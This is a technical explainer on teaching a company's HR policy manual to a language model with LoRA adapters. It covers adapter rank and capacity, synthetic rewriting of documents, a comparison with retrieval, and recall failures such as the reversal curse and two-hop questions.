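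They also trained the adapter with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates several answers to each question and training reinforces the correct ones. The adapter learned none of the secrets because the model almost never guessed one, so training had nothing to reinforce. Thinking Machines Lab had predicted something similar, reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward gives at most about one bit per answer. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore supplies at most about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about ten times that many weights. In the lab's reinforcement learning experiments, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning.

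If a firm fine-tunes a model on old HR emails to teach it the house style, the adapter could easily store salaries and staff numbers as well. The amount of information stored doesn't show how easily an attacker could extract it, but the firm should guard the adapter file as carefully as the emails.

### Does a higher rank store more per weight?

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, measured capacity using facts, and their result seems to contradict the table above. One dataset, PhoneBook, pairs invented names with phone numbers, and an answer counts only if every character of the number is right. The other, CounterFact, consists of statements that conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, such as "Paris is in Italy". They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B at ranks from 2 to 1,024 on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

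Higher ranks memorised more. At each rank, accuracy stayed steady up to a certain amount of data and then dropped sharply, and lower ranks dropped at smaller amounts. Back and colleagues calculated each adapter's efficiency by dividing the size in tokens of the largest set it could learn above a chosen accuracy by its number of weights. Efficiency peaked at low rank, typically around rank 4, and then declined. Tan and colleagues, however, found that storage per weight kept rising from rank 1 to rank 16.

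The two groups measured different things. Tan and colleagues gave the adapter more data than it could hold, trained it for a very long time and counted every bit it learned, including bits from partly learned sequences. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps of eight examples each and counted a set only if the adapter had learned nearly all of it.

Their design also guarantees that efficiency falls at high ranks, because the highest rank is 512 times the lowest while the largest set is only 20 times the size of the smallest. Once an adapter can learn all 20,000 tokens, doubling its rank halves its efficiency.

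Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the low-rank failures either. At roughly 25 tokens per entry, the largest PhoneBook set has about 800 phone numbers. A random ten-digit number carries 33 bits, so the set carries about 27,000. A rank-2 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 5.2 million weights, which should hold some 10 million bits. Over 1,500 training steps, each entry in the largest set appears only about 15 times, compared with about 300 times in the smallest set, so the drop in accuracy on larger sets may come mostly from the short training run.

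Back and colleagues' test is closer to what the firm would do, and their finding that a higher rank helps in a short run is useful. But it isn't good evidence that large adapters have more weights than they need.

### Low loss and wrong answers

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked for a formula linking rank to memory. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce text exactly, using adapters in the MLP layer of a single block. Some of the text came from ordinary documents, some was random tokens, and some was a version of PhoneBook. They measured how far training reduced the average loss per token, ΔL, and fitted

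ΔL = C · rᵃ · ℓ⁻ᵇ + d

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text in tokens, and C, a, b and d are constants fitted to the data. They call this the parametric memory law. With a and b positive, a higher rank increases the gain and a longer text reduces it. The formula explained more than 98% of the variation in every setting, from coherent text to pure noise.

The law covers only adapters that still perform poorly, since Xu and colleagues left out every run with a final loss of 0.69 or less. Baseten fitted a different curve for its clinical notes, in which each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009. The two curves look much alike over a modest range of ranks, and both imply that capacity grows smoothly with rank and that no single rank is correct.

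The cut-off of 0.69 is −ln 0.5, the loss on a token to which the model gives a probability of one half. If the right token has a probability above one half, it must be the most likely token, so a model that always picks the most likely token will get it right. At lower probabilities, another token may be more likely. One wrong token can also cause errors in everything after it, because the model continues from the text it has already written.

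Average loss can hide this. Suppose the firm's model should produce "Employees may carry over up to five days", and it gives every word a probability of 0.99 except "five", which gets 0.3 while "ten" gets 0.6. If each word is one token, the average loss is about 0.16, which looks excellent, but the model tells employees they can carry over ten days.

Xu and colleagues found many runs with a loss near zero but almost no correct tokens. The errors clustered at a few positions, and a higher rank did not fix them. In their tests of Qwen3 8B on random text, one position accounted for 28% of all first mistakes.

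On PhoneBook, rank mattered a great deal. These are the percentages of numbers that each model recalled perfectly, averaged over sets of 1,000 to 32,000 answer tokens:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.3 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 99.5 | 100 |

The comparison is unfair to Llama, which had to learn about two and a half times as many phone numbers as Qwen. Both models' sets had the same number of tokens, but Llama splits a phone number into fewer tokens.

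Even so, Llama's adapter was far from full. At rank 64 on one MLP layer it has 3.5 million weights, and the largest set contained about 8,000 phone numbers, or 266,000 bits. Learning them all would have meant storing only 0.08 bits per weight. Xu and colleagues then changed the loss to ignore tokens whose probability was already above one half, and recall with the same adapter rose from 59.3% to 87.0%. A more elaborate version, which also introduced the data in stages and focused on the text around each first mistake, reached 100%, so ordinary training had failed to use the adapter's capacity.

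### Attention layers or MLP layers

Adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues originally recommended and many people did, now looks like a mistake for most purposes. Thinking Machines Lab compared an attention-only adapter at rank 256 on Llama 3.1 8B with an MLP-only adapter at rank 128. The attention-only adapter did clearly worse, although the two had almost the same number of weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adapting both the attention and MLP layers was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. Biderman and colleagues found much the same pattern on code at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

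In Tan and colleagues' tiny model, MLP-only adapters also stored 1.5 times as much information per weight as attention-only adapters of about the same size. In Qwen2.5 0.5B they stored more than four times as much, 2.27 bits per weight against 0.53. The larger gap may be partly due to the choice of learning rate, since the attention-only adapter was very sensitive to it and stored nothing at a higher one.

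There are two plausible reasons. An MLP adapter changes the vector at the current position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions. MLP layers also contain most of the weights, about 81% in a Llama 3.1 8B block. Thinking Machines Lab points out that early in training, the layers with the most weights largely determine how learning one example affects the model's predictions on others. An adapter that skips those layers therefore can't imitate full fine-tuning.

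Back and colleagues tested adapter placement for factual knowledge. MLP-only adapters beat attention-only adapters in every setting they tried. Adapters on the first 16 of Llama's 32 blocks generally beat adapters on the last 16, and on CounterFact they sometimes beat adapters on all 32. These results agree with the earlier evidence that MLP layers in the lower half of the stack do much of the recall. But some of these narrower adapters failed to train reliably at low rank, so Back and colleagues adapted every layer in their main experiments.

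The layers where a model recalls existing facts may not be the best ones to adapt for teaching it new facts. Choe and colleagues found that models built on Qwen rely more on early attention layers than on MLP layers to recall existing facts, yet MLP adapters stored far more new data in Qwen2.5.

Biderman and colleagues also measured the rank of the changes that full fine-tuning makes to each matrix. After continued pretraining on code, this rank was 10 to 100 times higher than that of a typical adapter, and it grew with more data. It was higher in MLP layers than in attention layers, and higher in the middle blocks than in the first and last. These results suggest giving the MLP layers a high rank. They don't prove that a low-rank change would have failed, because full fine-tuning isn't restricted to low-rank changes.

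### Whether the manual fits

Suppose the firm's policy manual has 50,000 words, or about 65,000 tokens. The figure of 1 bit per token comes from common training datasets, and in-house prose may be harder to predict, so 4 bits per token is a more cautious allowance. At that rate, memorising the manual word for word takes at most about 260,000 bits. On Llama 3.1 8B, each unit of rank adds 2.6 million weights to an adapter that covers every matrix, enough to store 5.2 million bits at 2 bits per weight.

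| Training material | Tokens | Bits, at 4 per token | Lowest rank with enough room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy manual | 65,000 | 260,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 internal documents | 10 million | 40 million | 8 |
| A large archive | 1 billion | 4 billion | about 760 |

These are rough upper bounds on what the firm needs to store, because it doesn't need the exact wording. Choosing the right number of days from 32 plausible ones takes only 5 bits. If the manual contains 1,000 rules and each takes 10 bits, the facts take 10,000 bits in total.

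The estimate of how much the adapter can hold is also an upper bound, and probably a much looser one. If the firm's training used the weights as inefficiently as Xu and colleagues' ordinary training of Llama did, the adapter would store less than 0.08 bits per weight. At 0.08, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix would hold about 3 million bits, which is still more than ten times what the manual needs. The 10,000 documents, however, would need a rank of about 200 instead of 8.

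For a single manual, the firm doesn't have to worry about capacity at any common rank. If the model still gets the leave rule wrong, the more likely causes are too few repetitions, a poor learning rate or training text without questions phrased the way an employee would phrase them.

### Settings for style and settings for facts

House style carries very little information per example because every example repeats the same tone and layout, so a rank of 8 or 16 should be plenty. Baseten suggests that a templated business task may need only rank 4 to 8 even with hundreds of thousands of examples, though it hasn't tested this rigorously. If the firm wants only the style, it could also adapt just the attention layers, which may keep the model from learning facts as well.

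To teach the model facts, the firm should adapt the MLP layers in every block. Adapting the attention layers too makes the adapter about 50% larger, but it is the safer default because most published tests do so. Rank 16 to 64 is a reasonable starting point for a manual, and a large archive needs 256 or more. Back and colleagues found that a higher rank also helps in short training runs, even when a lower rank would be enough with longer training.

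At high ranks, the scaling constant α matters too. Biderman and colleagues trained rank-256 adapters on code with α at 32, 256 and 512, and 512 did much better at every learning rate they tried. They recommend setting α to twice the rank. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32 for every rank and still matched full fine-tuning, so the rule is probably not essential with a carefully tuned learning rate.

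In Biderman and colleagues' experiments, models trained at higher ranks forgot more, which is a reason not to set the rank higher than needed. They measured forgetting by the average score on three general reasoning tests. At the end of instruction training on code, a rank-64 model scored 50.9% and a fully fine-tuned one 41.4%. A rank-256 model trained on mathematics forgot nearly as much as a fully fine-tuned one. Biderman and colleagues describe rank as a way to trade learning against forgetting.

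Several methods are designed to set the rank automatically. AdaLoRA, which *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the pioneer, scores the parts of each adapter during training and shifts the parameter budget towards those that seem to matter most. A second family, covered in *RSRA* (2026), estimates each matrix's importance before training, for example from gradients on a small sample. *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) proposes training every layer at a high rank and cutting the excess rank afterwards.

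There is little reason to rely on these methods for facts yet. *LAARA* (2026) reports better results than fixed ranks with the same number of weights, but its tests cover language understanding and mathematics, not recall of new facts. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) warns that the importance scores are noisy because they depend on the learning rate and on which examples are in each batch. As with other LoRA variants, the reported gains may also disappear once the learning rate is tuned for every method. The method that cuts rank after training is the easiest to justify, since it starts from a plain adapter.

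To check whether an adapter is too small, the firm can train two or three on the same data at different ranks, such as 16, 64 and 256, and compare their loss curves. If the rank-16 loss matches the others at first and then falls more slowly, that adapter has run out of capacity. If all three finish with about the same loss, rank isn't the problem. The test should use the full dataset and the planned number of steps. When Baseten trained on only 5,000 examples, the lower ranks finished with lower loss, and the higher ranks did better only at 25,000.

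Because a low average loss can hide wrong answers, the firm should also ask the model a closed-book question about each important rule and check the probability it assigns to the key word, such as "five". Next, the firm can train on half the rules, with the same number of repetitions per rule. If recall of those rules improves sharply, the adapter was overloaded and a higher rank should help. If it doesn't, the firm should try more repetitions or a different learning rate. If the model can complete the manual's sentences but can't answer employees' questions, it probably needs different training text, not a higher rank.

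## Turning documents into facts a model can recall

The simplest way to teach a model the manual is to continue pretraining it on the manual's text. This lowers the loss but often leaves the model unable to answer questions about the text.

In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) at IBM trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct on documents about 24 invented companies, totalling about 85,000 tokens, slightly more than the firm's manual. Training raised the model's accuracy on the test questions from 6.8% to 13.6%. When asked who founded one of the companies, the trained model gave Emily Carter, a former graphic designer, but the founder in the documents is Emily Chen, a former kindergarten teacher. More training didn't help. The loss on a separate set of questions reached its lowest point within seven passes through the documents and then rose sharply.

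Next-token training only rewards the model for predicting each word from the exact words before it. In the manual, "five" comes right after "Employees may carry over up to", and a model can learn to write "five" after those words without linking the number to leave in other contexts. It may then fail to recall the number when an employee asks "I've got eight days left, do I lose them in January?", because the question contains none of those words.

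### What a model attaches a fact to

Web text used for pretraining may contain the test questions, or something close to them. To rule that out, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They wrote one six-sentence biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, and trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half. The training data contained every fact in the test and examples of the question format, but no questions about the people in the test half.

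The model could predict the first token of each fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time, yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A larger model that read the biographies 1,350 times did no better. Fine-tuning on questions didn't solve the problem, whether with LoRA at any rank tested or with full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the model easily memorised nearly all the answers for people in its question training, but this didn't help it answer questions about anyone else.

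Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model and trained a simple classifier to read each fact from its internal vectors at different points in a biography. The classifier identified the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding details together, learning something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", instead of linking it to the person's name. A question that gives only the name therefore lacks the details the model needs to recall the employer. Birth dates were a partial exception, with 33% accuracy, because they always came straight after the name.

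When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%, and the classifier could read almost every fact right after the name. If the order keeps changing, the name is the only clue that always comes before the employer, so the model has to use it. Five versions with new wording but the same order gave 41% accuracy, and five shuffled versions of the same sentences gave 70%. Shuffling the sentences only once per person gave 4.4%, since each fact appeared in just one context.

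Questions can also help a model recall facts if they come early enough in training. A model trained on the biographies and questions about half the people together, rather than one after the other, scored 86.6% on questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

These were tiny models trained only on biographies. A pretrained model's training data already describes millions of people and places in varied forms, so the model should be better at attaching facts to names. IBM's result suggests that it still has difficulty learning facts from a document that gives each one only once.

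### One paragraph of the manual, step by step

The usual remedy is to have another model write the missing variety. Suppose the manual's paragraph on carry-over reads:

> Employees may carry over up to five days of unused annual leave into the next calendar year. Carried-over days lapse after 31 March. Employees on parental leave may carry over their full balance.

The first step is to split the manual into passages short enough for the generating model to cover completely, while keeping each rule with its exceptions. Each passage should carry a label, such as "Leave policy, 2026 edition". *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell in early tests when the training text left out details like the title or company name. The label matters even more here because the 2023 edition gave a different figure, ten days.

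Next, a model writes many versions of each passage:

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Under the 2026 leave policy, staff can take as many as five unused days into January, as long as they use them by 31 March. Anyone on parental leave keeps their whole balance. |
| Reordered paraphrase | After 31 March, leave left over from last year is gone. The 2026 leave policy lets employees bring forward five days at most, or all of it if they are on parental leave. |
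| Summary | 2026 leave policy, carry-over: five days at most, to use by 31 March; no limit for staff on parental leave. |
| Question and answer | "I have eight days left. Will I lose any in January?" "Yes, three, unless you are on parental leave. The 2026 leave policy lets you carry over up to five." |

Every version names the policy, much as repeating a person's full name instead of using "she" helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The answer also gives a reason, because Han and colleagues found that training on short answers without explanations led to poor accuracy.

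The third step, which is easy to skip, is to check the generated text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of text that a model wrote from a paragraph about a neighbourhood in Fresno, California. According to the source paragraph, builders largely developed the neighbourhood "in the 1950s through the 1970s". One version changed this to homes from "the 1950s and 1970s" and added that Fresno was California's fifth-largest city, although the prompts included an instruction to stick to the text. For the firm, a similar error could drop the parental leave exception, and the adapter would then learn the wrong rule. A second model can compare each version with its source, and a simple script can flag any number missing from the source.

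The firm then shuffles all the versions together with the original text and trains on the mixture. The mixture should include the question-answer pairs from the start, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography test this worked far better than adding them afterwards.

The last step is a closed-book test. Someone in HR should write the questions without looking at the generated ones, and some questions should cover rules for which the training set contains paraphrases but no questions. If the model does well only on the rules that had training questions, it has probably memorised the question-answer pairs.

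### How much the rewriting helps an adapter

Back and colleagues tested this recipe with LoRA on a benchmark they call PaperQA. They took the introductions of 15 recent machine-learning papers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 30 questions about each, 450 in all. The questions were split evenly between specific facts, relationships between ideas and the logic of the argument. GPT-4.1 wrote the training text and graded the answers from 0 to 10. Every adapter had rank 16 and trained for 1,000 steps.

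| Training text | Average tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original introduction | 947 | 3.19 | 4.59 |
| 40 question-answer pairs | 1,401 | 5.89 | 5.41 |
| Original + 40 pairs | 1,841 | 6.30 | 5.37 |
| 8 summaries + 40 pairs | 2,995 | 6.38 | 5.66 |
| 4 rewrites + 40 pairs | 3,004 | 6.65 | 5.43 |
| All four kinds | 4,088 | 6.82 | 5.61 |

Question-answer pairs helped the most by far, and for Llama each further kind of text added a little. Qwen gained only about one point in total. Even the best score is mediocre. On the grading scale, an answer with a significant error or omission scores 4 to 6, and a mostly correct one scores 7 to 9.

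Back and colleagues concede that question-answer pairs may do well partly because the test is also made of questions. Another reason is that many test questions probably closely resembled training questions, since 40 questions on an introduction of 947 tokens, or about 700 words, must cover most of what it contains. That overlap is fine for a firm as long as it can anticipate what employees will ask.

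Adapters trained on text from GPT-4.1 performed better than those trained on text the 8-billion-parameter models wrote for themselves. The smaller models also had trouble producing 40 pairs reliably.

### Scaling up the synthetic text

Other researchers have generated far more text, with hundreds of tokens for every token in the source. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, which prompts a model to list the entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas, and then to write about how pairs and triples of them relate. From 265 long texts totalling 1.3 million tokens, GPT-4-Turbo produced 455 million tokens, which the researchers used to continue pretraining Llama 3 8B, updating all its weights. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about those texts, closed-book accuracy rose from about 39% to 56.2%. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised accuracy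 by about the same amount.

SEAL trains the model that generates the training text. The model writes text from a passage, a copy trains on it, and the copy's score on questions about the passage becomes the model's reward. SEAL used LoRA for the copies, and with only about five samples per passage it beat both simple prompting and GPT-4.1's output. But it needs test questions in advance, and its advantage disappears when much more text is generated. Tang and colleagues generated 120 million tokens with each of several methods from 200 Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Closed-book accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B was 74.2% with SEAL and 86.9% with plain paraphrasing. SEAL's output had become very repetitive, and a standard file compressor shrank it to about a nineteenth of its size, compared with about a fifth for the paraphrases.

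Active Reading has the model propose ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it or drawing analogies, and then write text that follows those suggestions. SPA, Tang and colleagues' own method, replaces the suggestions with seven fixed prompts for things like key concepts, a case study, a discussion between two readers or a teacher's explanation. On SQuAD, Active Reading reached 90.3% and SPA 91.3%, but question-answer pairs alone reached 89.6%. When there is enough text, a more elaborate method seems to make little difference.

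The differences on QuALITY are also small. SPA scored 57.0% with 455 million tokens, against EntiGraph's published 56.2%. When Tang and colleagues reran EntiGraph with its original code and data, they got 54.5%. That is 1.7 points below the published score, a larger gap than the 0.8 points between SPA and published EntiGraph. SPA's advantage is mainly cost, because it used a generating model about 50 times cheaper than GPT-4-Turbo.

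Han and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off for each of four earlier recipes as they added text, and that none matched retrieval. When they mixed question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents in equal amounts, accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens. They suspected that the pairs teach a general habit of recalling facts while the documents supply the facts. To test this, they mixed documents from QuALITY with question-answer pairs from an unrelated medical dataset, and the mixture did better than the documents alone. Using pairs about the QuALITY texts instead worked better still, so the pairs supply facts too. Their final recipe also prompts the generator to focus each document on a particular question, which makes the documents cover more varied topics.

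KItCAT trains on the original documents without any generated text. Pulivarthi and colleagues replace a random portion of the input tokens, with 15–30% working best, and keep the target the same. The model might have to predict "Officer" after "the irrigation Scientific" instead of "the Chief Scientific". Because the input changes on every pass, the model can't rely on the exact wording. On the invented companies, this raised accuracy from 13.6% to about 27%. Ordinary training on about 397,000 tokens of paraphrased text did about as well, but writing that text and training on it took more than six times the computation. The gains were much smaller on two other models, including Qwen3-14B, which went from 9.1% to 12.9%.

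Combining KItCAT with about 833,000 tokens of EntiGraph text gave the best result, but the model still answered only 53.1% of the questions correctly. This is the closest published test to what the firm would do, with a rank-128 adapter on every layer and a similar amount of source text.

| Method | Weights trained | Synthetic tokens | Closed-book result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back and colleagues' mixture | LoRA, rank 16 | About 4 per source token | 6.8 out of 10 on PaperQA |
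| KItCAT | LoRA, rank 128 | None | About 27% on Companies |
| KItCAT with EntiGraph text | LoRA, rank 128 | 0.8 million, 10 per source token | 53.1% on Companies |
| SEAL | LoRA in the original design | Five samples per passage; 120 million in the rerun | 74.2% on SQuAD in the rerun |
| EntiGraph | All | 455 million, 350 per source token | 56.2% on QuALITY |
| Active Reading | All, in Tang and colleagues' tests | 120 million, 4,000 per source token | 90.3% on SQuAD |
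| SPA | All | 120 million, 4,000 per source token | 91.3% on SQuAD |
| Synthetic Mixed Training | All | 700 million, about 400 per source token | 68.2% on QuALITY |

Neither Tang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues mention an adapter in their training settings, so the table lists their runs, including the rerun of SEAL, as training all the weights. The two QuALITY scores come from different versions of Llama and different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable.

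### Whether training now beats retrieval

Two of these studies report that a model trained on the documents can match or beat one that looks things up. Tang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the correct SQuAD passage with every question, and it scored 91.4%. After training on SPA's synthetic text, it scored 91.3% without the passage. This is a demanding test of the trained model in one way, because real retrieval sometimes misses the right passage. But the source was about 30,000 tokens, less than half the length of the firm's manual, and each question concerned a single short passage. Reaching 91.3% took 4,000 synthetic tokens for each source token.

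Han and colleagues' comparison is closer to a working system. Their retriever picks 128 passages, a second model reranks them, and the top eight go into the prompt of the untrained model. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on QuALITY, a set of medical records called LongHealth, and FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings.

| Test | Questions | Model | Retrieval | Trained, closed-book |
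|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 4,609 | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| QuALITY | 4,609 | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| LongHealth | 400 | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| LongHealth | 400 | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| FinanceBench | 150 | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| FinanceBench | 150 | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% |

Training did better in five of the six rows, but most of the margins are thin. For Llama, the lead is about seven questions on FinanceBench and about five on LongHealth. By a rough calculation, only Llama's gain on QuALITY is clearly larger than chance could produce. The trained models did better still with retrieved passages added, so the firm can use both.

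QuALITY and LongHealth are also multiple-choice tests, which are easier for a model that has partly learned a fact, because it only has to recognise the answer. The firm's employees will ask questions without answer options.

The retrieval system was good, but the model reading the passages had only 8 billion weights. A firm that uses retrieval can send the passages to a much stronger model, while training limits it to models whose weights it can change. Even a small model does better with more text in its prompt. When Back and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the whole story, it scored 70.2% on QuALITY, two points above Han and colleagues' best trained Llama. The two studies are only loosely comparable, but their retrieval scores for that model were close, at 63.8% and 65.3%.

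LoRA still trails retrieval by a wide margin. In Back and colleagues' tests, a rank-16 adapter raised Llama's closed-book score on QuALITY from 32.0% to 42.4%, which was still more than 20 points behind retrieval. The gap was the same for Qwen3 8B. Back and colleagues trained for only 250 steps, and none of the three LoRA studies here trained on hundreds of synthetic tokens per source token, so this evidence doesn't show whether the adapter or the shortage of text limited the models' scores. Given the capacity estimates for adapters, the shortage of text seems more likely.

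The method needs less computing time than it might seem. Han and colleagues estimate that their largest run, including generating the synthetic text, would take 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the chip always runs at its theoretical peak and counts one pass through the data, although they made two. From fitted curves, they also estimate that matching retrieval on QuALITY takes about 142 synthetic tokens per source token for an 8-billion-weight model and 102 for a 14-billion-weight one. If the first figure held for the firm's manual, the model would need about 9 million synthetic tokens. Even at ten times the estimated computing time per token, the work would take under three hours on one chip.

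Checking the text is a bigger problem, because nine million tokens is roughly seven million words, far more than anyone in HR could read. The firm would have to rely on automated checks to catch every version that dropped an exception or changed a number, and repeat the whole process whenever the manual changed.

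## What a model can do with facts learned by fine-tuning

Suppose the firm has trained its adapter on varied versions of the manual, and the model now answers HR's question about each rule correctly. Employees will still ask about a rule in reverse, about two rules combined or about how a change affects them. The manual doesn't state these answers outright, and the model may get them wrong.

### Asking the question backwards

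The manual says that employees on parental leave may carry over their full balance. A model trained only on that sentence will probably fail to answer "Who can carry over everything?", even though the answer is at the start of the sentence.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as who directed a certain film, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never did, and it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders, to teach the model that such sentences are reversible, did not help. Yet models easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt.

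The reversal curse seems to come from next-word prediction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" rewards a model for predicting B from text containing A, but not for predicting A from B.

Several later methods help models recall facts in the reverse direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both as written and with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that a different training objective raised Llama's accuracy on reversed questions from zero to about 70%.

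These methods may only teach the model the reversed fact as a second, separate fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on sentences preceded by a copy with some words blanked out. Accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities rose from near zero to 45%, but it fell to zero if the training never blanked out the name at the start of the sentence. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse differed as much as those of two unrelated facts. This comparison covered only 20 facts, but it suggests that the model stores the two directions separately.

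In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to answer reversed questions without writing out the reversed facts. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", along with statements that add no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from near zero to about 50%. It was close to 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long, and most phrases in a policy manual are longer than that.

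Writing the reversed sentence is much easier for the firm. The reordered paraphrase in the last section, which ends "or all of it if they are on parental leave", already trains the model to produce "parental leave" after a mention of the whole balance.

### Asking without the text that came before

A model's recall of a trained fact can depend on the text that came before it in training, as well as on the word order of the sentence that stated it. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about those facts one by one. One version used LoRA adapters on every MLP layer. The models recalled the later facts much less well, and word overlap with the reference answer fell by up to 56%. When the researchers put the preceding text before the question,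 making sure it did not contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

The parental leave rule is the third sentence in the firm's paragraph on carry-over. A model may have learned to write "full balance" only when the mention of parental leave follows the first two sentences, which an employee's question won't include.

Zhou and colleagues trace this to how training changes the weights. Some of the earlier tokens behind a prediction are relevant to the fact, like "parental leave", while others are only nearby, like "31 March". A training step ties the new answer to a mixture of the two. For a very simplified transformer after one training step, they prove that the model gives the new answer when both kinds of token are present and returns to its old associations when the nearby kind is missing.

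The fixes they tested did badly. Splitting passages into single sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt earlier ones, possibly because the model could no longer tell what "he" or "it" referred to. Paraphrasing reduced recall at every position. The paraphrasing result seems to contradict the biography experiments in the last section, but the rewrites that worked best there also changed the order of the facts. That is another reason for the firm to shuffle the rules within a passage.

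Changing the training objective also helps. Zhou and colleagues added a penalty that grows when the model's prediction from the last few tokens differs from its prediction from the whole passage. With the penalty, word overlap fell by 22.9% between the first fact and the last, instead of 41.8%. They trained the MLP weights directly, so the penalty is untested with an adapter. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher reads a passage up to some sentence and then predicts that sentence. The model in training sees the sentence alone and has to match the teacher's predictions, which pushes it to absorb the relevant information from the earlier text. This beat ordinary fine-tuning on questions about news-style and biomedical documents.

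If the firm wants closed-book recall, its question-answer training pairs shouldn't include the manual page they came from. *New News* (2025) reports that putting a context prefix in front of the training examples almost completely stopped Qwen2.5 models from learning the new facts. This is probably because the model can read the answer in the prefix, so training does little to store the fact in the weights.

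### Combining two rules

Suppose one section of the manual puts warehouse supervisors on grade 4, and another gives grade 4 staff 28 days of leave. To say how many days a warehouse supervisor gets, the model has to find the grade and then the allowance for that grade. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine separate facts learned by fine-tuning. The facts were about invented people, their spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 phrasings of every question. For 450 of the 693 sets of facts, the training data also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") to teach the models to combine facts. On the other 243, the models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They answered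 the combined question well if they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

One proposed explanation is that a transformer runs its blocks only once, in order, for each token it produces. If block 10 stores "grade 4 gets 28 days" and block 20 stores "supervisors are grade 4", the model retrieves the grade only after it has passed the block with the allowance. Once the model writes "grade 4", those words become part of the text, and every block can use them when it produces the next token.

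Work on facts from pretraining supports part of this. *MicroLens* (2026) examined how Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 blocks, names the capital of the state containing a given city. At the end of the prompt, the state typically became readable around block 23 and the capital around block 27, so the second step had few blocks left. Replacing the internal signal for Texas with the one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate step. The model answered only 25 of 46 such questions correctly, and in most of its errors it gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

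However, storage order can't be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning placed facts at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, but Balesni and colleagues found accuracy near zero. They also forced the order by training the first set of facts into blocks 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second into blocks 12 to 24, and the model still failed. They suspect that the model represents "grade 4" differently as an output and as an input, so that learning that supervisors are on grade 4 teaches it to output "grade 4", while the rule about allowances applies only when "grade 4" is an input. Nobody has tested this directly.

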